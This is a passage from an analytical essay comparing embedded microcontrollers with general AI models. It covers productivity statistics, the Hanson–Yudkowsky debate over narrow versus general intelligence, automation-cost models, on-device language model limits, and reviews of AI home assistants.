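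The need to reorganise might explain the small contribution so far, but the dates fit poorly. In the 2010s, forty years after the first microcontrollers, American productivity was growing slowly. On the same timetable, the connected devices that began to spread around 2008 would have their largest effect in the late 2040s, so it is too early to rule out a large effect. But a technology that never becomes important also starts with a contribution close to zero, so the comparison with steam is a reason to wait but not to expect a surge in growth.

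Steam also shows that one technology's contribution may reveal little about a wider transformation. British output grew by 0.6% a year between 1760 and 1780, 1.7% between 1780 and 1831 and 2.4% between 1831 and 1873. Steam never contributed more than 0.38 percentage points of that annual growth. Yet *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2004) found that technological change as a whole accounted for the entire acceleration in labour productivity. Embedded computers could likewise be a modest part of a group of technologies that together transform the economy. In that case, overall growth should eventually accelerate, as Britain's did.

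### What the statistics leave out

Another defence of embedded computing is that its main benefits do not appear in economic statistics. Products improve without a matching rise in price, and people gain time and safety that nobody buys or sells.

Price statistics can miss improvements in quality, because a computer that costs the same as last year's may be twice as fast. American statisticians adjust computer prices for this, which raises the estimate of ICT's contribution to growth. Crafts estimates that the adjustment raised it by a little less than 0.2 percentage points a year, compared with the traditional methods then used in Britain. If statisticians missed improvements of that size in every product with a chip, the omission would matter, but it would still be much smaller than Edquist and colleagues' figure of 0.99.

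Car safety provides a more direct test. On the earlier, generous estimate, stability control would save about 6,500 American lives a year in a fully equipped fleet. American regulators value a life saved at about $13 million when they assess safety rules, which makes the benefit about $85 billion a year, or 0.3% of GDP. Because the devices took about 20 years to spread, they added around 0.015 percentage points a year that GDP does not record. That is a large benefit for one device, but a country would need dozens like it to raise its growth noticeably.

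Saved time could matter more. If embedded computers saved every American adult ten minutes of housework or waiting a day, and an hour is worth $20, the gain would be about $1,200 per adult per year, or roughly 1% of GDP. Spread over 20 years, that would add about 0.05 percentage points to annual growth. Ten minutes is a generous assumption, because the evidence on appliances gives little sign that their processors save much time. Earlier statistics also missed unpaid benefits, such as the hours saved by electric laundry equipment, so these omissions can explain the lack of a surge in measured growth only if they have grown.

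The objection that embedded chips are counted inside other goods is stronger. Statisticians classify a truck with a computer as a vehicle and a welding robot as machinery, so the chips in them do not count as ICT capital. Espinoza and colleagues' method therefore misses most embedded computers. It also misses industrial robots, which Graetz and Michaels credited with 0.36 percentage points a year in the countries they studied. That is far more than the estimate for connected devices, although much of it comes from the robots' motors, arms and installation.

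For the rest, spending on chips gives a rough sense of scale. The world spends about $22 billion a year on microcontrollers. If each dollar eventually brought $100 of benefits beyond its cost, the total would be $2.2 trillion a year, or about 2% of world GDP. Spread over the fifty years that embedded computers have taken to become common, that is 0.04 percentage points of growth a year. The true ratio is unknown, and some machines could not exist without their chips. But to add half a point a year, each dollar spent on chips would have to bring well over $1,000 of benefits.

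A large gain in one industry can be too small to notice in the national figures. By 1997, on-board computers had raised the trucking industry's use of its trucks by about 3%. Trucking companies produce roughly 1% of American output, so the computers gave national output a one-time increase of about 0.03%.

### General AI by the same measure

General AI models, which economists usually call generative AI, have been in wide use for much less time, and forecasts of their effect differ as widely as those for the Internet of Things. The US Congressional Budget Office assumes that generative AI will raise total factor productivity growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, making output 1% higher by 2036. In November 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic calculated that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth.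 In early 2026 they lowered the figure to between 1.0 and 1.2.

| | Internet of Things | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect so far (points a year) | About 0.01 (United States, 2008–2014) | No agreed figure |
| Lower projection | 0.24 to 0.36 (United States, at full adoption) | 0.1 (United States, to 2036, total factor productivity only) |
| Higher projection | 0.99 (world, 2018–2030) | 1.0 to 1.2 (United States) |
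| Commercial interest behind the higher projection | Ericsson sells mobile network equipment | Anthropic sells AI models |

If Ericsson's figure is suspect because of its source, so is Anthropic's. The lower projection for AI is also smaller than the one for connected devices, so the forecasts alone do not show which technology will matter more. Both AI forecasts depend on what models can do, and Anthropic's original calculation assumed no improvement beyond the models of late 2025. Better models would raise that estimate, but tasks that still need people could limit total output, as the next section discusses.

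Some economists think the gains have already arrived. Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average for the previous decade, The Decoder reports. He describes a J-curve, in which measured productivity first falls while companies train staff and redesign their work, then rises as the investment pays off. David made much the same argument about electricity. In Fortune (2026), Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics points to the ICT industries, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell.

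However, output often grows faster than employment. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that the gap has been at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950. Growth also did not accelerate further after picking up in 2025. Output per hour rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, slightly less than the average since late 2019.

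Bontadini and colleagues attribute a full percentage point of growth a year from 2017 to 2024 to software and software research, and argue that AI therefore already has a material effect on the official figures. Their estimate is better read as an upper limit on AI's contribution, because it also covers payroll systems, games and every other kind of program, and most of the period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

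If AI were behind the recent improvement, the industries that use it most should have improved most. The Economic Innovation Group (2026), an American research organisation, compared each sector's change in productivity growth with its use of AI and found a weak positive relationship. Retail is the main exception, since it uses little AI but improved a great deal. Excluding it more than doubles the correlation, but leaving out the sector that fits worst is a poor way to test a theory. As with connected devices and national growth, a correlation does not show which caused which, because successful companies can afford to try new tools.

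The gains are also concentrated in a relatively small group of industries. The Kansas City Fed's *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* calculates that this group produced most of the improvement since 2022, while the weaker industries, which make up about 64% of the economy, contributed nothing on balance. This is not yet the pervasive rise in productivity that the middle level of transformation requires.

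Rubinton and Patro (2026) point out in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* that AI has a clearer effect on GDP through spending on data centres and equipment. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not anyone later uses it to work faster, just as selling a connected toaster does. Such spending is evidence of what investors expect but provides little evidence about productivity.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, call generative AI's effect on labour productivity uncertain, but say it could last longer than that of most inventions. Many innovations raise growth only while they spread. Stability control, for example, adds nothing more to growth once every car has it. A general-purpose technology can keep growth high for longer because it prompts new inventions, and a tool that makes research more efficient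 can also prolong growth. Baily and colleagues find suggestive evidence that generative AI is both. A microcontroller can also prompt new inventions, such as an engine redesigned around it, but people have to think of them.

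## Whether many narrow capabilities amount to a general one

Embedded computers have added little to measured growth so far, but each new one can take on a different task. If enough narrow machines together covered most of what people do, it might not matter that none of them was general. The economist Robin Hanson, the engineer Eric Drexler and the writer Kevin Kelly have each defended a version of this idea, though they were writing about AI, not microcontrollers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagrees, arguing that general intelligence can do things that no collection of narrow tools can.

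### Competence as many small tools

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints blog posts from late 2008 in which the two argued about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would far surpass everything else within weeks or hours. Much of their disagreement was about what competence consists of.

Hanson thought that a tool needs a few key ideas and then "thousands of small insights" from the many people who build and use it. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use his team's tools to build better tools, then use those to build even better ones. If a few deep insights were enough, his team should have pulled far ahead of everyone else. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

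Hanson later compared minds to cities, which improve as people get many details right, and he expected minds to improve the same way. By one estimate, the land in and around New York was worth $28 trillion in 2006, mostly because of how the people there are organised. Yet nobody has a theory of cities that would let a planner design a far better one from scratch.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson described intelligence as a collection of "not-fully-general tools". He said that most of the value of what people learn at school or at work lies in specific skills, and only a little in very general ones. Innovation follows a similar pattern. For example, the biggest jumps in the performance of the best locomotives since about 1800 account for only a small part of the total improvement. If he is right, a chip that times an engine's spark and a system that can write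 a legal brief differ mainly in how many tools they contain.

The Cyc project came close to directly testing whether many narrow capabilities amount to a general one. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to give a computer common sense by having people enter facts and rules by hand. Hanson admired it, while Yudkowsky thought it would not become intelligent no matter how large a computer it ran on. After decades of work, Cyc still had a far narrower range than a large language model.

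Language models also owe their competence to an enormous amount of accumulated content, which supports Hanson. But a single training procedure extracted that content from text, so nobody had to write it piece by piece. Yudkowsky was also wrong to suspect that a mind roughly as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 1996, since today's most capable models need data centres.

### A service for every task

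In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes that general AI could consist of a very large number of separate services. He pictures all possible tasks as a surface and each service as a tile that covers part of it. One service might translate documents and another might design aircraft parts. Complicated services would call on simpler ones.

If a farmer wanted to find diseased leaves in photographs of an unusual crop, the system would first represent the request as a list of numbers, chosen so that similar tasks have similar lists, and look for the service with the closest match. Drexler cites an algorithm that can find 100 close matches among more than ten million entries in milliseconds. If the best match recognises diseases in a different crop, a training service could adapt it using the farmer's photographs. If that failed, a research service could try new designs and training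 methods. Drexler concludes that such services would together be a general artificial intelligence, even though no part of the system would be a general agent.

Drexler's is the best argument that narrow parts can add up to a general whole, but it depends on services that develop other services. He equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. The microcontrollers in cars and kitchens can't do this, so engineers do it for them. Embedded computers and their engineers together do have a general capability, but people supply the general part, so new capabilities come at the speed and cost of human work.

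In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson compared the proposal with the way companies divide up work. A company tends to keep a task in-house if the task needs close coordination with the rest of the business, and to buy other services from outside suppliers. Karl Marx expected a few giant firms to take over the economy, but they did not, and Hanson saw no reason why AI should merge into one system either.

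Critics whom Hanson quotes thought a single system would have large advantages. Rohin Shah expected separate services to arrive first, but pointed out that in vision and language, systems trained on a whole task had overtaken systems engineers assembled from parts. Another objection is that many tasks do not divide neatly, so combining modules for a new task requires a broad understanding of the world. Driver assistance, as described earlier, ran into this problem.

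Both sides turned out to be partly right. Companies now sell many specialised AI services, as Drexler expected, but they often build these services by instructing or further training the same general AI model, which supplies most of their competence.

### Whether any mind is general

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kelly rejects the idea of general intelligence, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions and that no creature leads in all of them. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. In his view, the human mind is also specialised, having evolved to keep people alive on this planet. He adds that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind built to do everything would do each job worse than a specialist.

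Kelly's squirrel example makes a point that both sides accept. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who takes general AI very seriously, also says that animals and machines already outperform people in narrow domains, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. There are also trade-offs between general and specialised systems. A one-dollar chip can time an engine's spark better than a language model in a data centre, because the model's answer would arrive too late.

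*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* considers the possibility that generalists will always be far worse than specialists. Mathematicians have proved that no program can perform well in every possible environment, but a useful system only has to perform well in most of the environments that people care about. The definition of general capability used here likewise requires competence at most kinds of intellectual task, not the best performance at each. People run the economy even though they are far worse than calculators at arithmetic. Kelly gives a good reason to expect specialised controllers to survive, but he does not show that a broadly competent system is impossible or unimportant.

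### The last gear

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the ability to achieve goals in many different fields without using excessive resources. His main example is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, and its prefrontal cortex about six times as large, yet only humans build cities and spacecraft. He takes this as a slight hint that general intelligence might be like a machine that becomes far more powerful once its last gear is in place.

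Hanson told AI Impacts that humans became somewhat better than chimpanzees at watching others, copying them and controlling their own movements and voices. In his account, these modest improvements, rather than one final missing capability, took humans past a threshold after which each generation could build on what the previous one had learned.

But in Hanson's account, too, a small difference in ability had an enormous effect. So whether general intelligence differs from narrow competence in degree or in kind matters less than whether its consequences differ. If they do, the difference should show in how much work machines can do, how much each new task costs, and whether the machines speed up the research that improves them.

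### How much work machines cover

A simple model shows why coverage matters. Suppose that producing anything requires a fixed set of tasks, and that extra work on one cannot make up for missing work on another. Economists call such tasks strict complements. At first people do all of them. Machines then take over a share *s* of the work at no cost, and the workers they free move to the tasks that remain. Each unit of output now needs only 1 − *s* as much labour as before, so the same workforce can produce

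$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

times as much. If machines do half the work, output doubles. At 90% it rises tenfold, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten again. Only at 100% does the supply of labour stop limiting output.

The strict model makes several unrealistic assumptions. Machines are never free, retrained workers can't do every remaining job, and energy, land or materials may run short before labour does. People also invent new tasks, so the set of tasks is not fixed. The model is probably also too strict in assuming that no task can replace another. For example, a restaurant with cheap food and slow waiters can become a cafeteria.

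The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones relaxed that last assumption in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They used a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can make up for another. It is zero for strict complements. If σ is between zero and one, and machines can do their share of the work in unlimited amounts at no cost, output rises by a factor of

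$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the gains are much larger.

| Share of work done by machines | Output, strict complements | Output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | No limit from labour | No limit from labour |

Output still has a ceiling until machines can do everything. Growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", as Aghion, Jones and Jones put it. Some early evidence comes from research cited in *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), which suggests that slow innovation in some sectors holds back others that depend on them, and that this may explain part of the recent slowdown in productivity growth.

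The model also supports the case for narrow machines. American output per person has risen a little more than tenfold since 1870. If tasks are strict complements, narrow machines that did 90% of today's work would bring another roughly tenfold rise, with people doing the rest. The industrial revolution, which is at the top of the three levels of transformation, relied on looms, engines and lathes that could each do very little, while people supplied the general competence the factories needed.

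Embedded computers could therefore transform the world without general intelligence if they took over enough work. So far they have not taken over nearly enough. In the earlier illustration, the benefits of microcontrollers came to about 2% of world output, a gain that machines could achieve in the strict model by taking over just 2% of the work. The gain is small because most of these chips improve a machine that was already doing the job.

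### The price of one more task

How many tasks companies automate depends on the cost. Suppose an industry has 100,000 tasks. Automating the largest would save $1 billion of labour a year, the second largest half as much, the third a third as much, and so on down to $10,000. Automating all of them would save about $12.1 billion a year. In this example, companies will automate a task if the savings repay the engineering cost within five years.

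A company that builds a separate system for each task spends $2 million per task on software and testing. With a general system, it pays $10 billion once for training, then $20,000 per task to write instructions and check that they work.

| | Separate engineering | One general system |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest task worth automating | $400,000 a year | $4,000 a year |
| Number of tasks automated | 2,500 | 100,000 |
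| Share of labour saved | 69% | 100% |
| Total cost of development | $5 billion | $12 billion |

The general system costs $7 billion more but saves an extra $3.7 billion of labour a year, so it repays the difference in about two years. Separate engineering stops after 2,500 tasks, and a cheaper chip would hardly change that. Under the strict formula, stopping at 69% raises the industry's output about 3.3 times, while the general system removes the limit.

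These numbers are invented, and they favour the general system because they are based on the assumption that it can do every task once instructed. They also leave out the cost of running it, correcting its mistakes and building the new machines that many physical tasks would need. For 1,000 tasks instead of 100,000, separate engineering would cost $2 billion and would easily be the better choice. Narrow capability is a sensible way to automate a few valuable tasks that never change, and much of what embedded computers do fits that description.

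The sum also changes the implications of Hanson's claim that most value lies in many specific tools. If he is right, the cost of making each tool is extremely important, and a system that makes new tools cheaply could have a much larger effect than one that does not.

A general AI model could also reduce the cost of separate engineering by writing the software for narrow controllers. If that cost fell from $2 million to $50,000, companies could afford to automate every task in the example with ordinary microcontrollers. The machines would still be narrow, but their spread would be largely due to the general model.

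### Tools that improve tools

Yudkowsky thought that the largest difference between general intelligence and other tools would come from feedback. He compared it to a bond. If an investor spends the interest each year, their total earnings grow at a steady rate *m*:

$$y = mt$$

If they use the interest to buy more bonds, growth depends on how much they already have, and it becomes exponential:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = my, \qquad y = e^{mt}$$

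An AI that improves its own methods of thinking would be reinvesting in this way. Yudkowsky did not believe such simple equations could describe a real AI, but he expected the feedback to break past trends.

Feedback does not always lead to rapid growth. In a nuclear reaction, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. If each neutron leads on average to 0.9994 more, a single one starts a chain of about 1,700 neutrons and then the reaction dies out. If each leads to 1.0006, the reaction keeps growing. Yudkowsky gave the example of a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. A compiler that makes programs faster can compile itself, but it might become 50% faster once and never improve again. He thought a self-improving AI would probably either stall like this or advance explosively, because steady progress would require an unlikely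 balance.

Hanson replied that earlier inventions had also opened new ways to grow. He expected AI to follow a familiar course, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates with the progress from gears to steam engines to railways. Each technology was a starting point for the next, over decades or centuries.

Embedded computers do very little to improve later generations of embedded computers. A fuel controller can run for 20 years without contributing anything to the design of the next one. Microcontrollers do run some of the equipment in chip factories, so better control can lead to better chips, but people have to design both the equipment and the chips.

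The chip in a bank card can produce digital signatures, but it cannot discover flaws in the method it uses. General AI models can contribute to research directly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how one of the company's models, working with a single researcher, found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, that experts had missed in two years of study. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

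AI also appears to be speeding up AI research. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predictions to earlier dates in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because it estimated that AI was already accelerating research at one laboratory. Yudkowsky described this feedback, but by December 2026 it had not produced a leap within weeks or hours. He had also expected one system to pull far ahead, whereas several companies had models of similar ability. He never gave a date, so his prediction could still come true.

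Two obstacles could weaken the feedback. Kelly points out that thinking is only part of science. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow, and physicists a thousand times cleverer would still need a particle collider. Fisher and Severini also cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, as the easier discoveries run out. At that rate, research effort has to grow by about 5.5% a year to keep progress steady. An AI that doubled every researcher's output once would make up for about 13 years of decline, so lasting acceleration would require the AI to keep improving.

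### Digital Gaia

Vernor Vinge used the name Digital Gaia for a superhuman network of embedded processors. In *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), his notes for a talk, he listed it as one of four routes to the Singularity, by which he meant the arrival of minds that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect. The network would connect sensors, motors and processors everywhere, including inside people and everything they make. He considered this a "clearcut, credible path". In his notes, Vinge mentions novels by Karl Schroeder in which specks of intelligent dust can evolve an aircraft on request.

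Together, the devices would have enough storage for a large model. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would fit into about a million typical microcontrollers if they stored nothing else, which is a tiny fraction of the number in use.

Coordination would be much harder. A language model calculates each word in a series of steps, and each step needs the results of the one before. If the model had 100 steps and sending results from one group of devices to the next took 50 milliseconds, every word would take at least five seconds. In a data centre, the same messages take millionths of a second. Devices also fail or lose their connection. If each were available 99.9% of the time, about 1,000 of the million would be missing at any moment, so the network would need spare copies of everything. Many sensors run on small batteries, which would drain quickly under such a load.

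The network would also need some way to learn. A program trains a model by measuring the error in the model's answers and adjusting its weights to reduce that error. Thermostats, cameras and electricity meters have no shared measure of error, and most of them cannot change their own programs. They belong to different owners, and many use incompatible standards. The closest thing to a single system so far is probably a botnet such as Mirai, in which coordination improved only the devices' ability to flood a website with data.

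Rodney Brooks has compared creating an artificial intelligence by accident to accidentally building a 747. An airliner has millions of parts that must work together, and nobody would expect them to come together by chance, however many parts were available. For the same reason, connecting more devices such as thermostats to the internet is unlikely to produce a mind.

Evolution produced brains without a designer, and training has given language models abilities that no engineer specifically planned. But both processes test huge numbers of variations and keep the ones that work better. A network of household devices does not do this unless someone sets it up to. If someone instead connected the devices to a general AI model in a data centre, the intelligence would come from that model, not from the number of devices.

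### What general models could do in late 2026

In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That now looks far too long. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. They had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reached as much as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

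Kelly wrote in 2017 that he could find no evidence of exponential growth in AI's performance, by any measure. METR's results are evidence of such growth, though most of its tasks involve software and the longest time horizons come from tasks whose answers are easy to check. A model could have a very long time horizon in programming and still be unable to plan a wedding, so the measure is better evidence of how capable a model is within a field than of how many fields it can handle.

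The Remote Labor Index is a better test of breadth. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would find an AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The best system at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, while two other leading models scored about 21%. These scores did not require a separate system for each kind of project.

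A success rate of 41% saves less than 41% of the labour, because someone has to check which results are good. If checking took a tenth as long as doing the work, people would spend 59% of the original time on the projects that failed and 10% on checking, or 69% in all. The same freelancers could then complete about 1.45 times as many projects in the same time. This is a large gain for one kind of work, but it is far from removing the need for people, and the index covers only work that someone can do remotely on a computer.

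Models do worse when a task has no clear right answer. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. As it reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), no model did any task as well as Epoch would expect an employee to. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two scored almost the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to accept their first attempt, reuse existing ideas and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

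Those weaknesses matter most for feedback, because research depends on choosing good questions and noticing when a result is wrong. They also suggest that human judgement will limit output in the near future. If models become very good at everything that is easy to check, people will spend more of their time on judgement, and overall progress will increasingly depend on how quickly they can do it.

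Even so, there is strong evidence that general models differ in practice from embedded computers. A single model can attempt an architectural drawing, a data analysis and a search for flaws in a code without an engineer redesigning it. Its competence is uneven, and the model may well consist of many small tools, as Hanson believes. But it acquires those tools together and applies them to new requests, which no collection of fixed controllers does.

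### Institutions and readings of history

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones.

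Their argument fits the slow start of electricity in factories. It also points to a weakness in the coverage model, in which displaced workers move to new tasks at once. A hospital that buys an AI system has to decide who checks its advice and who is responsible for mistakes, and it may have to wait for regulators to approve the change. A general model is easier to start using than a factory robot, because employees can try it by typing a request, while the robot needs new equipment around it. But reorganising a hospital around AI could still take many years.

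If institutions set the pace of change, general AI may for some time have no larger effects than a successful narrow technology. The two would still differ, because a general model can take on more work each time an organisation finds another use for it.

Fisher and Severini argue that disputes like this one depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, with a looser group of sceptics. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, sees technological progress as a series of S-shaped curves that together form an endless exponential. The forecaster Theodore Modis, using similar data, believes the apparent exponential is the middle of one large S-curve that will eventually level off. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so past data can't easily settle which of them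 is right.

Exponential curves and S-curves have both misled people. Early in the twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted that progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. A century later, Modis fitted an S-curve to American internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, but it has since passed 90%.

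Hanson and Yudkowsky similarly disagree about which parts of history are relevant. Hanson draws his examples from companies, cities and locomotives, where improvement was nearly always gradual. Yudkowsky draws his from the evolution of human intelligence, where a fairly small change in the brain had enormous consequences. Neither choice is obviously wrong, and knowing more about computer chips would not settle which is better.

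However, measurement can settle some of the dispute. Hanson told AI Impacts that he might change his mind if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and he wanted researchers to track how much of the work in American jobs had been automated. Large language models are a strong candidate for such an innovation, although thousands of smaller improvements went into them. The evidence on automation will take longer to collect, because it depends on both what the models can do and how employers use them.

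## General AI models placed inside devices

A device can use a general AI model by running it on its own processor, or by sending requests to a model in a data centre and acting on the replies. Many phones do both. A door lock with a one-dollar chip can use only a remote model, because it has far too little memory to run one itself.

### Fitting a model into memory

A model normally needs enough working memory for all its weights. Engineers often shrink each weight to four bits, or half a byte, so a model with 3 billion weights needs

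$$3 \text{ billion} \times 0.5 \text{ bytes} = 1.5 \text{ gigabytes}$$

A recent phone can spare enough memory for the 3-billion-weight model. A microcontroller with 512 kilobytes, four times the typical amount, could hold about a million four-bit weights if it stored nothing else. That is plenty for a small learned model that recognises a worn bearing, but the larger model needs about 3,000 times as much memory.

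Some language models are much smaller. The one in *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) has 0.3 billion weights and takes up 173 megabytes, which is still more than 300 times the memory of that microcontroller. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), a study of models on Android phones, tested only those with 0.5 to 9 billion weights. Smaller models often reason too poorly to help people much, and larger ones typically exceed a phone's memory.

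Engineers can ease these limits. Apple (2025) compressed a model of about 3 billion weights to two bits each, which halves the memory requirement calculated above to 0.75 gigabytes. One of its 2026 models has 20 billion weights, which would need 10 gigabytes at four bits. Apple keeps the whole model in flash storage, which is larger but slower than working memory, and uses only 1 to 4 billion of the weights at a time. Flash is too slow to supply new weights for every word, so the software chooses a set when a request arrives and changes it only occasionally.

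### How fast it can answer

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the processor has to read all the active weights from memory. The top speed for one user is therefore roughly the memory bandwidth (how much data the memory can deliver each second) divided by the size of the model:

$$\frac{50 \text{ gigabytes per second}}{1.5 \text{ gigabytes}} \approx 33 \text{ tokens per second}$$

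That is faster than most people read. A faster processor would not raise this limit, because memory speed sets it. Actual speeds are lower. The 173-megabyte model produced 466 tokens a second on an iPad Pro, which required reading about 81 gigabytes of weights a second, roughly half of what the tablet's memory can deliver.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to a model with 8 billion four-bit weights. The limit is 19 tokens a second on a leading phone and 838 on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. A data centre can also read each weight once and use it for many people's requests at the same time. A phone normally serves one person, as *MNN-AECS* (2025) points out, so it has no other requests to combine.

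### Local and remote models

| | Model in the device | Model in a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | No network trip, but slower generation | A network trip, then fast generation |
| Privacy | Speech and pictures can stay in the device | Speech or pictures leave the device |
| Energy | The device supplies all of it | The device powers only its sensors and radio |
| Lost connection | Keeps working | Stops working |
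| Largest practical model | About 9 billion weights on a phone, or more with tricks such as Apple's | The largest available |

The speed advantage often claimed for running models locally depends on the length of the answer. The 8-billion-weight model takes at least 5.3 seconds to produce a 100-token reply on the phone. The H100 could produce it in 0.12 seconds, so the remote model would finish first even if the network added half a second. For a one-token answer, such as "yes", the phone would probably be faster.

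Local language models use too much energy for most small devices. A phone that draws 5 watts while producing 19 tokens a second uses about 26 joules on a 100-token reply. The same energy would run a one-milliwatt sensor for seven hours.

Neither arrangement suits the fast feedback control that embedded computers do. An engine at 3,000 revolutions a minute turns once every 20 milliseconds, while a model that produces 33 tokens a second takes 30 milliseconds to produce one. A general model could choose a room's temperature or a car's destination, but a simpler controller would still have to run the boiler or the brakes.

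### Assistants in phones

By 2026 leading phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models with up to about 4 billion weights. Apple released a rebuilt version of its assistant, Siri, the same year. Models on the phone handle some requests, and larger models in data centres handle the harder ones. Apple's human graders preferred the new 3-billion-weight model's answers to its predecessor's on 45.6% of prompts, and the older model's on 23.3%. This comparison shows progress between generations but doesn't measure how often the assistant does what its owner asked.

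Reviewers disagree about the new Siri. In *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, Christoffel (2026) was satisfied after using a test version for a month. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) found the underlying models well behind those of the leading AI companies, and would still use ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple factual question. He thought Siri's advantages were that it comes with the phone, can draw on personal information and can act inside other apps.

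### Assistants in homes

Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of its voice assistant based on general AI models, in 2025. *Amazon’s Next-Gen Voice Assistant* reports that it uses Anthropic's Claude among other models, and that Amazon planned to offer it on nearly every current Echo speaker. An Amazon executive said in early 2026 that tens of millions of people were using it and having two to three times as many conversations as with the old Alexa. Some of the extra conversations may have been users repeating requests that failed the first time.

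The early versions were sometimes worse at simple jobs. Kevin Roose of The New York Times, quoted by 9to5Mac, found the preview of Alexa+ "noticeably worse than the original Alexa at some basic tasks". Google's replacement for its home assistant had similar trouble. Google promises in *Gemini for Home* that people can turn off every light except those in the office with one sentence. Gizmodo's reviewer confirmed that the new assistant could carry out several commands at once, but found it slower than the old one and no more accurate. SlashGear's reviewer, in *Can Gemini Make Google Home Less Awful?*, liked the finer control of devices, but the assistant gave him false information about his own light bulbs. These individual experiences don't establish how common the failures were.

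A language model can do worse at simple commands than a less capable, older assistant. Older assistants mostly matched speech to a fixed list of commands, while a language model writes the command itself and may write one that the house cannot carry out. In *Trail*, Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026) gave three small models control of an imaginary home with four devices. When asked to turn on a bedroom air conditioner that did not exist, the largest model wrote a command for it anyway. When asked to secure the front door for the night, it wrote one command to unlock the door and another to lock it.

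Masood and colleagues' remedy, a system called Trail, has the model choose from lists of what the home contains instead of writing commands. The model, which has 4 billion weights, chooses a room, then a device in that room, then an operation. Trail multiplies the probabilities of the three choices and carries out the operation only if the product is at least 0.27. For example, it would act on probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, whose product is 0.65, but not on 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, whose product is 0.21.

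Trail was right 85.3% of the time when the researchers changed the homes or the wording, compared with 69.8% for a model of the same size that they had trained to write commands. In familiar homes, the model that wrote commands did slightly better, at 89.7% to Trail's 86.2%. Trail's accuracy also depended on how people phrased their requests. It was 99.4% for standard commands, which nearly always named the room, the device and the setting, and 88.5% for colloquial commands that were just as specific. It fell to 70.3% when the speaker gave only a goal, such as wanting to feel cooler. Someone who gave 20 commands a day would see a mistake about every eight days at 99.4% accuracy, and about six mistakes a day at 70.3%. Accuracy might be higher in a real household, because many of the test requests were deliberately impossible.

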